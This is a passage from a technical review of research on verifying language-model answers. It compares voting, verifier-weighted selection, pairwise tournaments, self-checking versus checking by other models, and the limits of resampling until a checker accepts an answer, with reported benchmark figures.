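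The comparison was with voting at almost the same compute. Scoring 32 solutions added about 2 percent to the compute, less than generating one more solution would have, and a 33rd vote would have changed very little. This is therefore good evidence that some checking can help even at a small budget. Each gain on AIME is less than one problem out of 30, so the results on the other two benchmarks matter more than their size suggests.

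However, the verifier was a separate, smaller model, so the solver was not checking its own work. The verifier had learned to rank right solutions above wrong ones by training on ten models' solutions to more than 11,000 problems. The budget doesn't include the compute for that training.

Montgomery and colleagues also compared their combined methods, which use a small verifier, with Heimdall, a generative verifier with 32 billion parameters. The combined methods scored 6.1 points higher on AIME 2025 at a budget of 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per problem, and 2.5 points higher at twice that budget. Heimdall overtook them at about 2.2 × 10¹⁶ operations, roughly the compute needed to generate 35 unchecked solutions, when it checked each solution twice. As in Singhi and colleagues' experiments, written checks became worthwhile only once extra solutions added little.

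### When the verifier is larger than the solver

Scoring adds so little compute in Montgomery and colleagues' system because the verifier is much smaller than the solver and reads only the final solution, without the long reasoning before it. In *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, the verifier is larger than the solver (7 billion parameters versus 1.5 billion), and a weighted vote among 25 solutions took almost six times as much compute as a plain vote among the same 25.

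At roughly equal compute, plain voting did better than a weighted vote. Plain voting with 25 solutions averaged 56.2 percent accuracy over five benchmarks, using an estimated 44.6 trillion operations per problem. The weighted vote with five solutions averaged 54.5 percent and used 52.0 trillion. The weighted vote was ahead only on MATH, by 78.0 to 76.5 percent, probably because the verifier was trained on data from MATH and was more reliable there than on the other benchmarks.

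The main method in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* uses the verifier while the solver is still writing. The solver proposes one step at a time. One score estimates whether the step is correct, and another estimates whether the solution so far is likely to lead to the right answer. The higher the two scores, the more likely the system is to accept the step. If it rejects the step, the solver proposes another, up to five in all. If it rejects all five, it picks one at random, with better odds for those that scored higher. The system generates five solutions this way and then takes an ordinary vote.

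Because this method changes which solutions the model writes, it can produce right answers that ordinary sampling would rarely reach. It averaged 63.1 percent, but used 290 trillion operations per problem. Another method that uses a verifier to guide the writing was closest in compute, at 288 trillion operations, and reached 57.5 percent. The weighted vote among 25 solutions reached 59.4 percent with 253 trillion.

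The main comparison does not include plain voting at 290 trillion operations, which would have allowed about 160 solutions. Going from 5 to 25 solutions raised plain voting's score by 3.2 points, and it would have needed another 6.9 to match guided voting. That seems unlikely if voting levels off in the usual way, so guided voting is probably better at this budget. This conclusion does not extend to a budget of 45 trillion operations, which is less than the average guided solution requires.

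Relying more heavily on the same verifier made results worse. Beam search keeps only the highest-scoring partial solutions at each step. When the verifier scored each step for correctness, beam search averaged 46.0 percent at 339 trillion operations, while a single attempt got 47.9 percent at 2.1 trillion. In one failure, on a problem about a number sequence, the search kept writing out more correct terms without getting closer to the answer.

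Verifiers can also overturn a correct vote. In one example, the question was whether the word "pink" would appear on a dictionary page with the guide words "parrot" and "property". It would, because it falls between them alphabetically. Most of the sampled solutions were correct, so voting gave the right answer. The verifier gave higher scores to solutions based on whether the words were related in meaning, and both the weighted vote and the guided method returned the wrong answer.

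### Answers that a program cannot match

Voting doesn't work for computer programs, because two correct programs may have almost no lines in common, so each would usually get only one vote. For such tasks, the choice is between picking one of several attempts and making a single, perhaps longer, attempt.

Singh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V1*, found that models often fail at picking because they rate solutions one at a time. On one programming problem, a model gave 12 of its 16 solutions the top score of 10 out of 10, though only four were correct. They therefore show the model two solutions side by side. Comparing all pairs among 16 solutions would take 120 comparisons, so they run a tournament with 16, 32 or 48:

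1. The model reads a pair of solutions and rates each from 1 to 10. The one with the higher rating wins.
2. The result gets a weight equal to the difference between the ratings divided by 9, but never less than 0.1. A solution's score is the weighted share of comparisons that it has won, with a tie as half a win.
3. The first comparisons pair solutions at random. The system then adds comparisons until every solution has met at least two others, choosing opponents with similar scores.
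4. In each later round, the system sorts the solutions by score and compares near neighbors, as in a Swiss chess tournament.
5. When the comparisons run out, the system returns the solution with the highest score.

For example, if a solution wins one comparison by 9 to 3 and loses another by 6 to 7, the comparisons have weights of 6/9 and 1/9. The solution's score is 6/7, or about 0.86, because the clear win counts for more than the narrow loss. An unweighted count would give 0.5.

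The later rounds compare solutions of similar quality because comparing a strong solution with a very weak one adds little information. On 131 programming problems, the tournament reached 76.3 percent accuracy with 48 comparisons, while randomly chosen pairs reached 72.5 percent, a difference of about five problems.

Singh and colleagues also matched the total number of model calls. With 64 calls, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model either wrote 16 solutions and compared them in a tournament of 48 pairings, or wrote 32 solutions and rated each one separately. The tournament averaged 45 percent on the programming benchmarks, and separate ratings averaged about 33 percent. The budgets were equal in calls but probably not in compute, because each comparison requires the model to read and judge two solutions.

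That test compared the tournament with another way of verifying. The tournament was also compared with a method in which the model repeatedly merges groups of four solutions into new ones. The tournament used fewer calls and did better on the 131 problems, partly because merging sometimes lost correct solutions. None of these comparisons included voting, even on the mathematics competitions that Singh and colleagues used, where a vote would have been possible. They show that comparing pairs is a better way to pick an answer than the other methods tested, but not that it is better than counting votes.

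They also tested the tournament on 300 real software problems from GitHub, with eight proposed fixes for each. The verifier saw only the problem description and the proposed changes. The first fix was right 26.3 percent of the time, the fix that scored highest when each was rated separately 28.3 percent, and the tournament's choice 33.3 percent. Comparison introduced an error in at least one case, where the model chose an elaborate change across two files over a short, correct one.

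### Finer scores for long tasks

*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem of equal ratings in another way. When a model writes "5" as a rating, it has also assigned probabilities to the other ratings. It might give one solution a 55 percent chance of a 5 and a 45 percent chance of a 4, and another a 90 percent chance of a 5 and a 10 percent chance of a 4. Both would receive a written rating of 5, but their expected ratings are 4.55 and 4.9.

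Kwok and colleagues use expected ratings on a 20-point scale. They average eight repeated ratings on each of three criteria: whether the work meets the requirements, whether the output has the right form, and whether the logs are free of errors. They then run a tournament in which they compare every attempt with its two neighbors in a random ring, pick out the leaders, and compare the other attempts with the leaders.

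In one test, a model had to judge two attempts to speed up a database query. Only one attempt had properly checked that the new query gave the same results. Ordinary ratings on a five-point scale tied in 88 of 100 trials and favored the correct attempt in the other 12, so settling the ties by coin toss would have made them right about 56 times. Expected ratings on the 20-point scale favored the correct attempt in 77 trials and the wrong one in 23.

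The method improved results on long agent tasks, in which a model runs commands and edits files. On Terminal-Bench V2, a set of command-line tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 83.1 percent of single attempts. When Google's smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash chose among five attempts, the success rate rose to 86.5 percent. At least one of the five attempts was right on 92.1 percent of the tasks, so Gemini's choices achieved a little over a third of the possible gain.

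On the 500 software problems in SWE-Bench Verified, the verifier chose among three attempts, one from each of three models, and scored 78.2 percent. That is 2.1 points above the three models' average, but only 1.4 points above the best of them, Claude Opus 4.5.

These comparisons set picking among several attempts against a single attempt that used a fraction of the compute. Generating five attempts takes about five times as much compute as generating one, even before the verifier compares them. With eight ratings on each of three criteria, comparing two attempts takes 24 evaluations, so the first ring of five comparisons takes 120, and the verifier has to read the records of two long attempts for each evaluation. The results show that a verifier can find better work among several attempts when no vote is possible, but not whether a longer single attempt would have gained as much with the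 same compute.

### Proofs, and the option of not answering

Votes are as hard to count for proofs as for programs, because two valid proofs of the same result may look very different. A system can still count votes for the proofs' final answers, but a flawed proof can reach the right answer.

Gupta and colleagues compared the two approaches on final answers. On 100 science questions, their step-checking system certified answers in 35 percent of attempts, and 87.6 percent of those answers were right. The system generated about as many tokens as eight ordinary attempts.

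Voting can also be set up to leave a question unanswered unless enough attempts agree. When Gupta and colleagues required all eight attempts to choose the same option, 35 of the 100 questions got an answer, and 29 of those answers (82.9 percent) were right. Checking did 4.8 points better, but the 95 percent interval for the difference runs from −8.2 to 18.5, so the data don't show which method is better.

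This alternative is voting with an equal budget, counting only output tokens. If the budget also includes the tokens that the verifier reads, voting can use 19 attempts. Accepting an answer only when all attempts that produced one agreed then gave 85.1 percent accuracy on 47 percent of the questions. With 30 attempts, which used 57 percent more total tokens than the verifier, the same rule gave 92.7 percent accuracy on 41 percent of the questions. Both figures are higher than the checking system's.

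The checking system may have room to improve, because it wasted much of its compute. In the main experiment, 37 percent of attempts failed for technical reasons. In a separate run with a different setup, 88 of 100 problems ran to completion, but in 52 of those the system failed to write the proof in a valid form, and no judge saw it.

Unlike a vote, the system also produces a step-by-step argument that a reader can inspect. To test these arguments, Gupta and colleagues gave the certified proofs, without the correct answers, to models from outside the system. These models accepted between 61.0 and 67.6 percent of the 105 proofs, depending on how the researchers combined the verdicts. The one model that reviewed every proof rejected the argument in 25 cases where the answer was right. No person or proof-checking program reviewed these verdicts, and the outside models saw shortened versions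 of the proofs, so some of the rejections may be mistaken.

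## Does a different model check better than the one that solved the problem?

A model that checks its own answer may repeat the misreading that caused the mistake. A model with different training might interpret the problem differently and catch the mistake. But the second model might be better at the task, in which case it could have solved the problem itself and saved the compute spent on the first model's attempts.

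Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, compared self-checking with checking by other models. They tested 37 open models from seven families on nine benchmarks. A family is a group of related models in different sizes, such as Meta's Llama 3. The benchmarks covered mathematics, general and scientific knowledge, and three kinds of generated puzzle: Sudoku, sets of logical constraints, and products of 4-by-4 matrices. In the main comparison, 21 models solved the problems and also judged one another's solutions, writing out their reasoning before giving a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect".

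### Verifier gain

Lu and colleagues measure a verifier by its verifier gain, which is the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the solver's accuracy. The share of correct verdicts is a poor measure because a verifier that accepts every answer is useless, but it still scores 90 percent if the solver is right 90 percent of the time.

Suppose a solver gets 60 of 100 problems right, and a verifier accepts 90 percent of the right answers and 30 percent of the wrong ones. It accepts 54 right answers and 12 wrong ones, so 82 percent of the accepted answers are right and the verifier gain is 22 points. If the verifier accepted 60 percent of the wrong answers instead, the gain would be only 9 points.

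Verifier gain is meant to predict how much a system improves by sampling answers until the verifier accepts one. Lu and colleagues tested this with 144 pairings of 12 smaller models, allowing up to ten attempts per problem. Pairings with a higher verifier gain improved more, and the correlation was stronger with ten attempts than with three.

The measure can still overstate the benefit of verification. For example, a solver might always get one problem right and another wrong, while the verifier accepts every right answer and half of the wrong ones. Two-thirds of the accepted answers would then be right, a gain of 17 points. But a system that samples until the verifier accepts an answer would still get the second problem wrong, so its accuracy would stay at 50 percent.

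Verifier gain also does not account for compute. In the first example, the verifier accepts 66 percent of answers, so the system needs about 1.5 attempts and 1.5 checks per problem. If a check uses as much compute as an attempt, the same compute would be enough for a vote among three attempts. Lu and colleagues did not compare against voting, so their results show which checkers are better but not whether any of them is worth the compute it uses.

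### Models are too kind to answers like their own

On average, models gained least from checking their own solutions, somewhat more from checking those of other models in their family, and most from checking those of models in other families. Better solvers were not better at improving their own results. Compared with weaker solvers, they accepted a larger share of the wrong answers from themselves and their own family, but a slightly smaller share of those from other families.

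Lu and colleagues also measured how similar two models' solutions were, using a program that converts texts to lists of numbers and compares them. The checker accepted more wrong answers when the solutions were more similar. For models from different families, greater similarity also went with a lower verifier gain.

Part of this pattern may simply reflect the strength of the solver, because a strong model that checks itself is checking a strong solver, while many of the models in other families are weaker. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Variation in Verification* that the mistakes of strong solvers are harder to spot. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68 percent of the wrong mathematics solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17 percent of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B.

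One of their examples shows why. Two people each pick one of the first six primes at random, and the problem is to find the probability that the sum is even. The small Llama model listed the cases correctly but then contradicted itself and answered 100 percent. Qwen2.5-72B noticed the contradiction and worked out the right answer, 13/18. OpenAI's GPT-4o overlooked the case where both people pick 2 but reasoned consistently from there to 25/36, and the same Qwen checker accepted that answer.

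Having the same model check its work in a new session seems to help little. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reanalyzed an experiment in which a model searched 30 pieces of work for 150 known errors. The reanalysis found no significant difference between a model that reviewed the work in a new session and one that could still see the conversation that produced it.

### Reasoning models already check while they solve

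Lu and colleagues also compared Qwen models before and after reasoning training. The training made the models better at solving problems and at checking answers from other model families, but they gained less from checking their own answers.

They attribute this to reasoning models already checking their work as they write it, which leaves less for a separate check to find. They searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check", "wait" and "that's wrong". At least one appeared in 96 percent of outputs from Qwen3 and 73 percent from the DeepSeek models, but in only 1 to 2 percent of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Qwen3 and the DeepSeek models gained almost nothing from self-checking, while Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 gained a little.

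This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. A model can write "wait" without finding a mistake, and the four families differ in other ways. Qwen3 and DeepSeek are also the better solvers, so they have fewer mistakes left to remove.

An earlier study seems to conflict with this. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that the benefit of self-checking grows with the compute used to train a model. They sampled 128 answers per question from each model, had the same model score them, and compared the accuracy of the high-scoring answers with the accuracy of all the answers.

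However, the benefit grew only when measured as a share of the room for improvement. If a check raises accuracy from 90 to 92 percent, the absolute gain is 2 points, but the relative gain is a fifth of the 10 points that were missing. The absolute gain showed no such trend. With one scoring method, it was 2.8 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model and 2.1 points for the 72-billion-parameter one. Song and colleagues also ran their main experiments on base models, which have not had the later training that teaches models to follow instructions or reason at length. A base model may well get better at self-checking as it grows, then lose most of that advantage once later training teaches it to check its work while solving the problem.

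Both studies found that checking helps on the same kinds of tasks. Song and colleagues found gains of less than one point on trivia questions, where a model that can't answer a question can't recognize the right answer either. On small Sudoku puzzles, self-checking raised the 72-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 8.8 to 25.8 percent but didn't help the smaller models. The rules make a Sudoku solution easy to check in principle, but the model must be able to apply them.

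Lu and colleagues found larger gains from checking on mathematics, Sudoku and logical constraints than on knowledge questions or matrix products. Freivalds' method can check a matrix product without recomputing it, although Lu and colleagues write that no such shortcut exists. The method saves too little work to matter on matrices as small as 4 by 4.

### The same answers, judged by two checkers

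Comparing many models doesn't clearly separate the effect of the checker from the effect of the solutions it is given. In *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) changed only the checker and kept the solutions, the prompt and the decision rule the same.

The solvers were three small models with 4, 7 and 12 billion parameters, and each wrote four solutions to each problem it was given. The problems came from GSM8K, MATH-500 and JEEBench, a set of questions from India's entrance exam for engineering colleges. Only two of the solvers were tested on MATH-500 and JEEBench. Half of the problems were originals, and the other half were versions with one condition changed by a model.

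If all four answers agreed, the system returned that answer without a check. Otherwise it gave a checker one solution for each distinct answer, but not the vote counts. The checker quoted the facts each solution relied on, judged whether the solution used them properly, and labeled it sound or flawed. If one solution was labeled sound, the system returned its answer. If several were, the system used the votes to choose among them. If none were, the system returned the majority answer.

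In one version the solver checked its own solutions. In the other the checker was gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. The researchers also let gpt-oss-120b reason freely and name the best answer, without the required form. The table gives accuracy in percent:

| Method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote among four | 88.5 | 56.4 | 24.0 |
| Solver checks itself | 85.1 | 54.1 | 21.8 |
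| gpt-oss-120b checks, same form | 93.5 | 62.3 | 27.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b judges freely | 94.1 | 66.0 | 36.7 |
| At least one of the four is right | 94.5 | 68.8 | 41.8 |

Self-checking scored 3.3, 2.3 and 2.2 points below the vote, although the last difference could be due to chance. When gpt-oss-120b checked the answers using the same form, it scored 5.0, 5.9 and 3.5 points above the vote. On GSM8K, the solvers corrected 18 wrong majority answers but replaced 57 correct ones with wrong answers, while gpt-oss-120b corrected 61 and replaced two.

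Free judging did better still, with gains of 5.6, 9.6 and 12.7 points. The form required so much evidence that gpt-oss-120b often called every solution flawed. On JEEBench it accepted only a quarter of the correct answers, so the system usually fell back on the majority answer.

The solvers' own checks often failed even when they covered the relevant part of the problem. In one problem, Sara earns $4 each time she mows the lawn after the first four times. The solver quoted this condition word for word and then approved a solution that paid her for every mowing.

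gpt-oss-120b had one unfair advantage. It had helped to screen the altered problems, so it had already solved every one that made it into the test. But it also beat the vote on the original problems, by 3.8, 6.7 and 2.8 points with the form and by more when it judged freely.

### How strong a verdict has to be

A vote is also evidence, so a checker's verdict should overturn it only if the verdict is strong enough. Agrawal and colleagues measure that strength with the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely a right answer is to receive a given verdict than a wrong one. On GSM8K, the solvers judged 57.0 percent of right answers correct, but also 36.5 percent of wrong ones, a ratio of 1.6. gpt-oss-120b judged 86.7 percent of right answers correct and 1.8 percent of wrong ones, a ratio of 47.5 when calculated from the unrounded shares.

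Suppose three of the four solutions give one answer and the fourth gives another. On the problems that Agrawal and colleagues set aside for development, an answer with three votes was right 77.8 percent of the time, or odds of about 3.5 to 1. An answer with one vote was right 9.7 percent of the time, or odds of about 0.107 to 1.

The new odds after a verdict are the old odds times the likelihood ratio. The single-vote answer overtakes the majority only if the ratio is greater than 3.5 / 0.107, or about 32.

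| Checker that calls the single-vote answer sound | Likelihood ratio | New odds | Chance that the answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The solver | 1.6 | 0.17 to 1 | 15% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 47.5 | 5.1 to 1 | 84% |

When the solver approves the single-vote answer, that answer is still far less likely to be right than the majority answer, but when gpt-oss-120b approves it, it is slightly more likely to be right than the majority answer.

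Other votes are easier to overturn. If two solutions agree and the other two each give a different answer, the ratio has to exceed 9.7. For a two-two tie, any ratio above 1 is enough. The solver's verdict is therefore good enough to break ties but too weak to overrule a majority. Much of the loss from self-checking came from a rule that let these verdicts overrule the vote, and using them only to break ties could have avoided it.

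The threshold of 32 is an estimate. When Agrawal and colleagues recalculated it using only three-to-one votes from all the GSM8K problems, it rose to 51.9, slightly above the ratio for gpt-oss-120b. The model still overturned 14 such votes, correcting ten wrong answers and replacing two right ones with wrong ones. The simple calculation leaves out the model's verdict that the majority's solution was flawed, which also counted as evidence. Most of the model's other corrections came from closer votes, where its ratio was well above the threshold.

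### Was the stronger checker worth its compute?

gpt-oss-120b has 116.8 billion parameters but activates only 5.1 billion per token. By the rule of two operations per active parameter, it uses less compute per token than two of the three solvers. It does need far more memory, because the computer has to store all the parameters.

Free judging increased total tokens, including input tokens, by 21 percent on GSM8K, 49 percent on MATH-500 and 69 percent on JEEBench. Adjusted for model size, it required roughly 14, 31 and 44 percent more operations, which is the compute the solver uses for half an attempt to two attempts. A fair comparison would be with a vote among five or six of the solver's attempts.

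Agrawal and colleagues did not run a larger vote, and they list a vote among eight as a missing comparison. A larger vote probably wouldn't change the result. Going from three votes to four added only 0.6, 1.4 and 0.9 points, so one or two more attempts would be unlikely to add 5.6 to 12.7 points.

The other missing comparison, gpt-oss-120b's accuracy when it solves the problems itself, matters more. When it picks among the four answers, its accuracy can't exceed their coverage, which was 41.8 percent on JEEBench. Solving the problems itself would remove that limit and save the compute used for the four attempts, about 7,500 tokens per JEEBench problem.

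The way the researchers built their altered problems strongly suggests that gpt-oss-120b scores higher when it solves problems itself than when it judges the small models' answers. They accepted an altered problem only if gpt-oss-120b and another model both solved it without help and got the same answer as the model that wrote it. With the first alteration, 155 of 200 JEEBench problems (78 percent) and 216 of 250 MATH-500 problems (86 percent) passed this test. If the agreed answers are right, gpt-oss-120b solved at least that share of the first versions by itself. As a judge of the small models' answers, it reached 36.7 percent on JEEBench and 66.0 percent on MATH-500.

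The altered problems may not be exactly as hard as the originals, although the small models' votes did about equally well on both kinds in JEEBench. Therefore, gpt-oss-120b would probably have done much better by solving the problems than by judging the small models' attempts. It is unknown how much compute solving them would have needed.

### Studies that let the checker solve alone

Zhang and Shrestha (2026), in *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model*, ran this comparison for 48 pairs of open models on mathematics, knowledge, code and reasoning. One model answered, and the other read the answer and either kept or corrected it. Both models in each pair took each role, which gave 96 combinations.

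When Qwen3-8B reviewed Llama-3.1-8B's answers to mathematics problems, accuracy rose by 33.2 points, but Qwen3-8B alone was 6.4 points more accurate than the reviewed answers. Across all pairs, when the stronger model reviewed the weaker model's answers, the results were more accurate than the weaker model's alone in 42 of 48 cases, but more accurate than the stronger model's alone in only one. When the weaker model reviewed the stronger model's answers, accuracy improved in eight of 48 cases and fell significantly in 22.

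The reviewer too often adopted errors from the solution it was checking. One question was how many numbers below 1,000 have exactly three divisors. The answer is 11, because these numbers are the squares of the primes up to 31. Llama stopped its list of primes at 29 and answered 10. Qwen answered 11 when it worked alone, but when it reviewed Llama's solution it copied the incomplete list and answered 10. On questions that only the stronger model could answer alone, it was right just 40 percent of the time after reviewing the weaker model's work.

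Review cost 2.6 to 2.8 times as much as one answer from the stronger model. Having both models answer separately and using a simple selector to choose between the answers worked better. This cost less than review and was 4.2 points more accurate than review by the stronger model, and about one point more accurate than the stronger model alone. A second model can therefore help, but one point is a small gain for an extra call.

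*Revision or Re-Solving?* (Ning, Li and Yu, 2026) reports a similar result on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. GPT-4o-mini scored 33.3 percent. Review by Google's Gemini Flash raised this to 87.4 percent, but Gemini Flash scored 89.9 percent without seeing GPT-4o-mini's answers. In the paper's other pairing, the reviewer scored three points higher with the first model's answers than without them, a difference of only six questions.

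The programming results were different. The reviewer did much better when given a review prompt and an empty program to fill in than when asked directly for a solution. Replacing the empty program with a real draft from the weaker model made the result worse. The improvement therefore came from the prompt and the program outline, neither of which requires a first model.

Frontier models show the same imbalance. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Zhang and Shrestha, 2026) had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's Codex GPT-5.5 review each other's programs. Claude fixed 26 of Codex's failed programs and broke five that worked, while Codex fixed three of Claude's failed programs and broke 13 that worked. Claude's review raised the share of working Codex programs from 71.6 to 89.7 percent, but Claude reached 91.4 percent when it wrote the programs itself, without review.

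Codex also improved when it reviewed its own programs, fixing 21 and breaking six. Self-review therefore provided most of the benefit of Claude's review, but the experiment didn't compare either one with a longer first attempt.

### When picking beats both voting and solving

A checker that picks among independent answers can sometimes do better than both the vote and its own attempt. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) tested this on questions about videos. The model Qwen3.5-27B answered each question eight times, and a second model watched the video and picked an answer. The second model also answered the questions without seeing the eight attempts. The table gives accuracy in percent:

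| Benchmark | Checker | Vote among eight | Checker picks | Checker solves alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video-Holmes | Phi-3.5-V (Microsoft) | 58.9 | 51.8 | 32.5 |
| Video-Holmes | Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) | 59.1 | 61.9 | 59.4 |
| Video-Holmes | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 58.9 | 62.0 | 54.1 |
| TempCompass | Muse Spark 1.1 | 79.2 | 87.2 | 88.3 |
| TempCompass | GPT-5.6 Sol | 79.1 | 88.5 | 87.4 |
| VRBench | Muse Spark 1.1 | 91.0 | 87.8 | 84.1 |

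When models picked from candidate answers, only GPT-5.6 Sol beat both the majority vote and its own score from solving the problems alone. Phi-3.5-V was far more accurate at picking than at solving, but the majority vote was more accurate than its picks. On TempCompass, Muse's picks beat the majority vote by eight points, but Muse did slightly better by solving the problems alone.

Both leads over the vote on Video-Holmes are uncertain. A checker sometimes gives an answer that none of the eight attempts gave, which means it is solving the problem rather than picking. When only picks from the eight attempts counted, neither lead was statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests. On TempCompass, GPT-5.6 Sol scored only about one point higher by picking than by solving the problems itself, and picking required eight attempts from another model. The study did not count tokens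 or test a vote over several of GPT-5.6 Sol's own attempts.

A separate checker may help most when a cheap model solves the problem and an expensive one checks the solution in few tokens. On 181 moderately difficult mathematics problems, Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4o alone scored 95.2 percent and wrote 482 tokens per problem. When the small model Qwen3-4B wrote the solutions and GPT-4o checked them, 95.4 percent of the accepted answers were right. GPT-4o wrote only 193 tokens per check, and Qwen3-4B wrote 551 tokens per solution, each costing much less than a GPT-4o token.

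The accuracy is the same, and GPT-4o writes 60 percent fewer tokens, but it also has to read the 551-token solution. If reading a token takes as much computation as writing one, this arrangement takes more computation than letting GPT-4o solve the problem, because GPT-4o processes 744 tokens to check a solution and 482 to write its own, not counting the problem text. The arrangement can still save money, because providers usually charge less for input tokens than for output tokens.

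## Do more layers of checking help?

A system can check an answer more than once by repeating one model's check, using a panel of different models, or having a second checker review the first one's verdict. Each layer takes compute and is worth it only if it catches mistakes the earlier layers missed.

### Three layers instead of one

The solver in the earlier example is right 60 percent of the time, and its checker accepts 90 percent of right answers and 60 percent of wrong ones. The table shows what happens to 100 of the solver's answers when the system adds equally good checkers.

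| Rule for accepting an answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 60 | 40 | 60.0% |
| One checker accepts | 54 | 24 | 69.2% |
| Two of two accept, independent errors | 48.6 | 14.4 | 77.1% |
| Three of three accept, independent errors | 43.7 | 8.6 | 83.5% |
| Three of three accept, identical errors | 54 | 24 | 69.2% |
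| At least two of three accept, independent errors | 58.3 | 25.9 | 69.2% |
| At least five of nine accept, independent errors | 59.9 | 29.3 | 67.1% |

Three independent layers work well here, but they reject 27 percent of the right answers and need up to three times as many checks as a single layer. If the system stops at the first rejection, it needs 2.4 times as many, because only 78 answers reach the second checker and 63 reach the third. If the checkers make identical errors, the second and third accept everything the first accepted, so they use more compute without catching any more wrong answers.

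A majority vote among the checkers does not help in this example, even though their errors are independent. Each checker accepts a wrong answer more than half the time, so adding checkers makes the majority more likely to accept it.

Independent layers also use compute that could go to other methods, such as voting. Suppose an attempt and a check each take one unit of compute, and the system samples answers until one passes all three layers. It then needs 1.9 attempts and 4.6 checks on average, or 6.5 units. A vote among seven attempts takes about the same compute. If the solver is right 60 percent of the time on every problem and its mistakes split evenly between two wrong answers, the vote is right 83 percent of the time, the same as three layers. If every mistake leads to the same wrong answer, the vote is right only 71 percent of the time, which is worse than three layers.

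A second-level checker judges the first checker's verdict instead of the answer. DeepSeek used one in training DeepSeekMath-V2, its model for mathematical proofs. In the example, the first checker gives 70 correct verdicts and 30 mistaken ones. If a second-level checker reversed 60 percent of the mistaken verdicts and 10 percent of the correct ones, 82 percent of the accepted answers would be right. If it agreed with the first checker's reasoning every time, the figure would stay at 69 percent.

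### The ceiling on resampling

A solver that keeps trying until a checker accepts an answer can stop at a wrong one. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, pointed out that these false positives limit what the solver can achieve, however large its budget.

Let a be the chance that an attempt is both right and accepted, and s the chance that it is accepted at all. According to Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, the chance of returning a right answer within N attempts is

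(a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

The first factor, the share of accepted answers that are right, does not depend on N. The second factor, the chance that the checker accepts at least one attempt, approaches 1 as N grows. In the example with one checker, a is 0.54 and s is 0.78. The chance of success is 54 percent with one attempt, 66 percent with two and 68.5 percent with three, and it never exceeds the first factor, 69.2 percent.

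The ceiling is lower for harder problems. If the solver is right in only 10 percent of attempts and the checker is unchanged, the ceiling is 14 percent. The checker is therefore most likely to stop at a wrong answer on the problems that need the most attempts.

Stroebl and colleagues measured the accuracy ceiling on short Python programs. They used each benchmark's ordinary tests as the verifier and a much larger set of tests to decide whether a program was correct. For some weaker models, the programs that passed the ordinary tests were correct less often than a single attempt by GPT-4o, so those models could not have matched GPT-4o however many attempts they made.

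They also penalized returning a faulty program. The best number of attempts was then often below ten, even though they did not penalize extra attempts. For a weak model, the best number could be zero if a faulty program did more harm than a correct one did good.

Iyengar later found that wrong programs from stronger models pass the ordinary tests more often. The pass rate for wrong programs was 1.5 percent for the small model Vicuna-7B and 31 percent for GPT-4o. This can be consistent with the result from Stroebl and colleagues, who measured the share of passing programs that are wrong. That share also depends on how many wrong programs a model writes. Suppose all correct programs pass. If a weak model is right 10 percent of the time and 1.5 percent of its wrong programs pass, about 12 percent of its passing programs are wrong. If a strong model is right 90 percent of the time and 31 percent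 of its wrong programs pass, about 3 percent are wrong.

A verifier that gives scores can raise the ceiling by accepting only answers with high scores. With a stricter threshold, the verifier in the example might accept 50 percent of right answers and 10 percent of wrong ones. Then 88 percent of accepted answers would be right, but the solver would need 2.9 attempts per accepted answer instead of 1.3.

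Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) show in *ROC-n-reroll* that as the threshold rises, the odds that an accepted answer is right approach the solver's own odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the highest scores. With the solver's odds of 1.5 to 1 and a ratio of 10, the limit would be 15 to 1, or 94 percent. If some right answers score higher than every wrong one, the limit is 100 percent.

Best-of-N approaches the same limit but does worse than resampling at equal compute. Dorner and colleagues also proved that results at small budgets cannot predict the limit. Small budgets allow only lenient thresholds, so two verifiers can perform equally well at a small budget but very differently when a larger budget allows stricter thresholds.

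### When a vote among checks makes things worse

Iyengar also derived that a majority vote among checks lowers the ceiling if it increases the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of right ones. In the first table, moving from one checker to a majority of nine multiplies the acceptance of right answers by 1.11 and of wrong answers by 1.22, so the ceiling falls.

To test this on real checkers, he used existing verdicts from eight language models on solutions by Llama-3.1-70B. He compared one check by a randomly chosen model with a majority vote among nine such checks. On MATH-500, the vote accepted 95.5 percent of right answers, up from 93.1, and 53.4 percent of wrong ones, up from 50.7, which is a larger relative increase. Accuracy changed by between −0.3 and +0.1 points. On GPQA's science questions, the vote accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones.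 Accuracy rose by 1.2 points with four solutions per problem and by 4.8 points with 64.

But using nine checks took extra compute in those comparisons. Iyengar also compared fixed budgets, counting each solution or check as one unit of compute and allowing between 16 and 1,024 units per problem. On GPQA, always using nine checks scored 3.8 points below the best possible division of the budget on average, while always using one scored 2.6 points below. On MATH-500, the losses were 1.7 and 0.1 points. Always using nine checks was therefore worse than always using one, even on GPQA, where more checks helped when the number of solutions was fixed. Iyengar did not include a plain vote among the solutions in the comparison.

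*Beyond the Answer Key* (Mazdarani and Toxtli, 2026) studied repeated checks on a much simpler task, in which models judged worked solutions to equations such as 4x + 7 = 2x − 5. Some solutions used the usual method, and others used a valid but unusual one, such as first doubling both sides. In each group, a third were fully correct, a third had an error that led to a wrong answer, and a third had an error but still reached the right answer.

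The table gives the percentage of the 1,080 unusual solutions for which each model correctly judged whether every step was valid. The fine-tuned models were trained on 27,000 labeled solutions.

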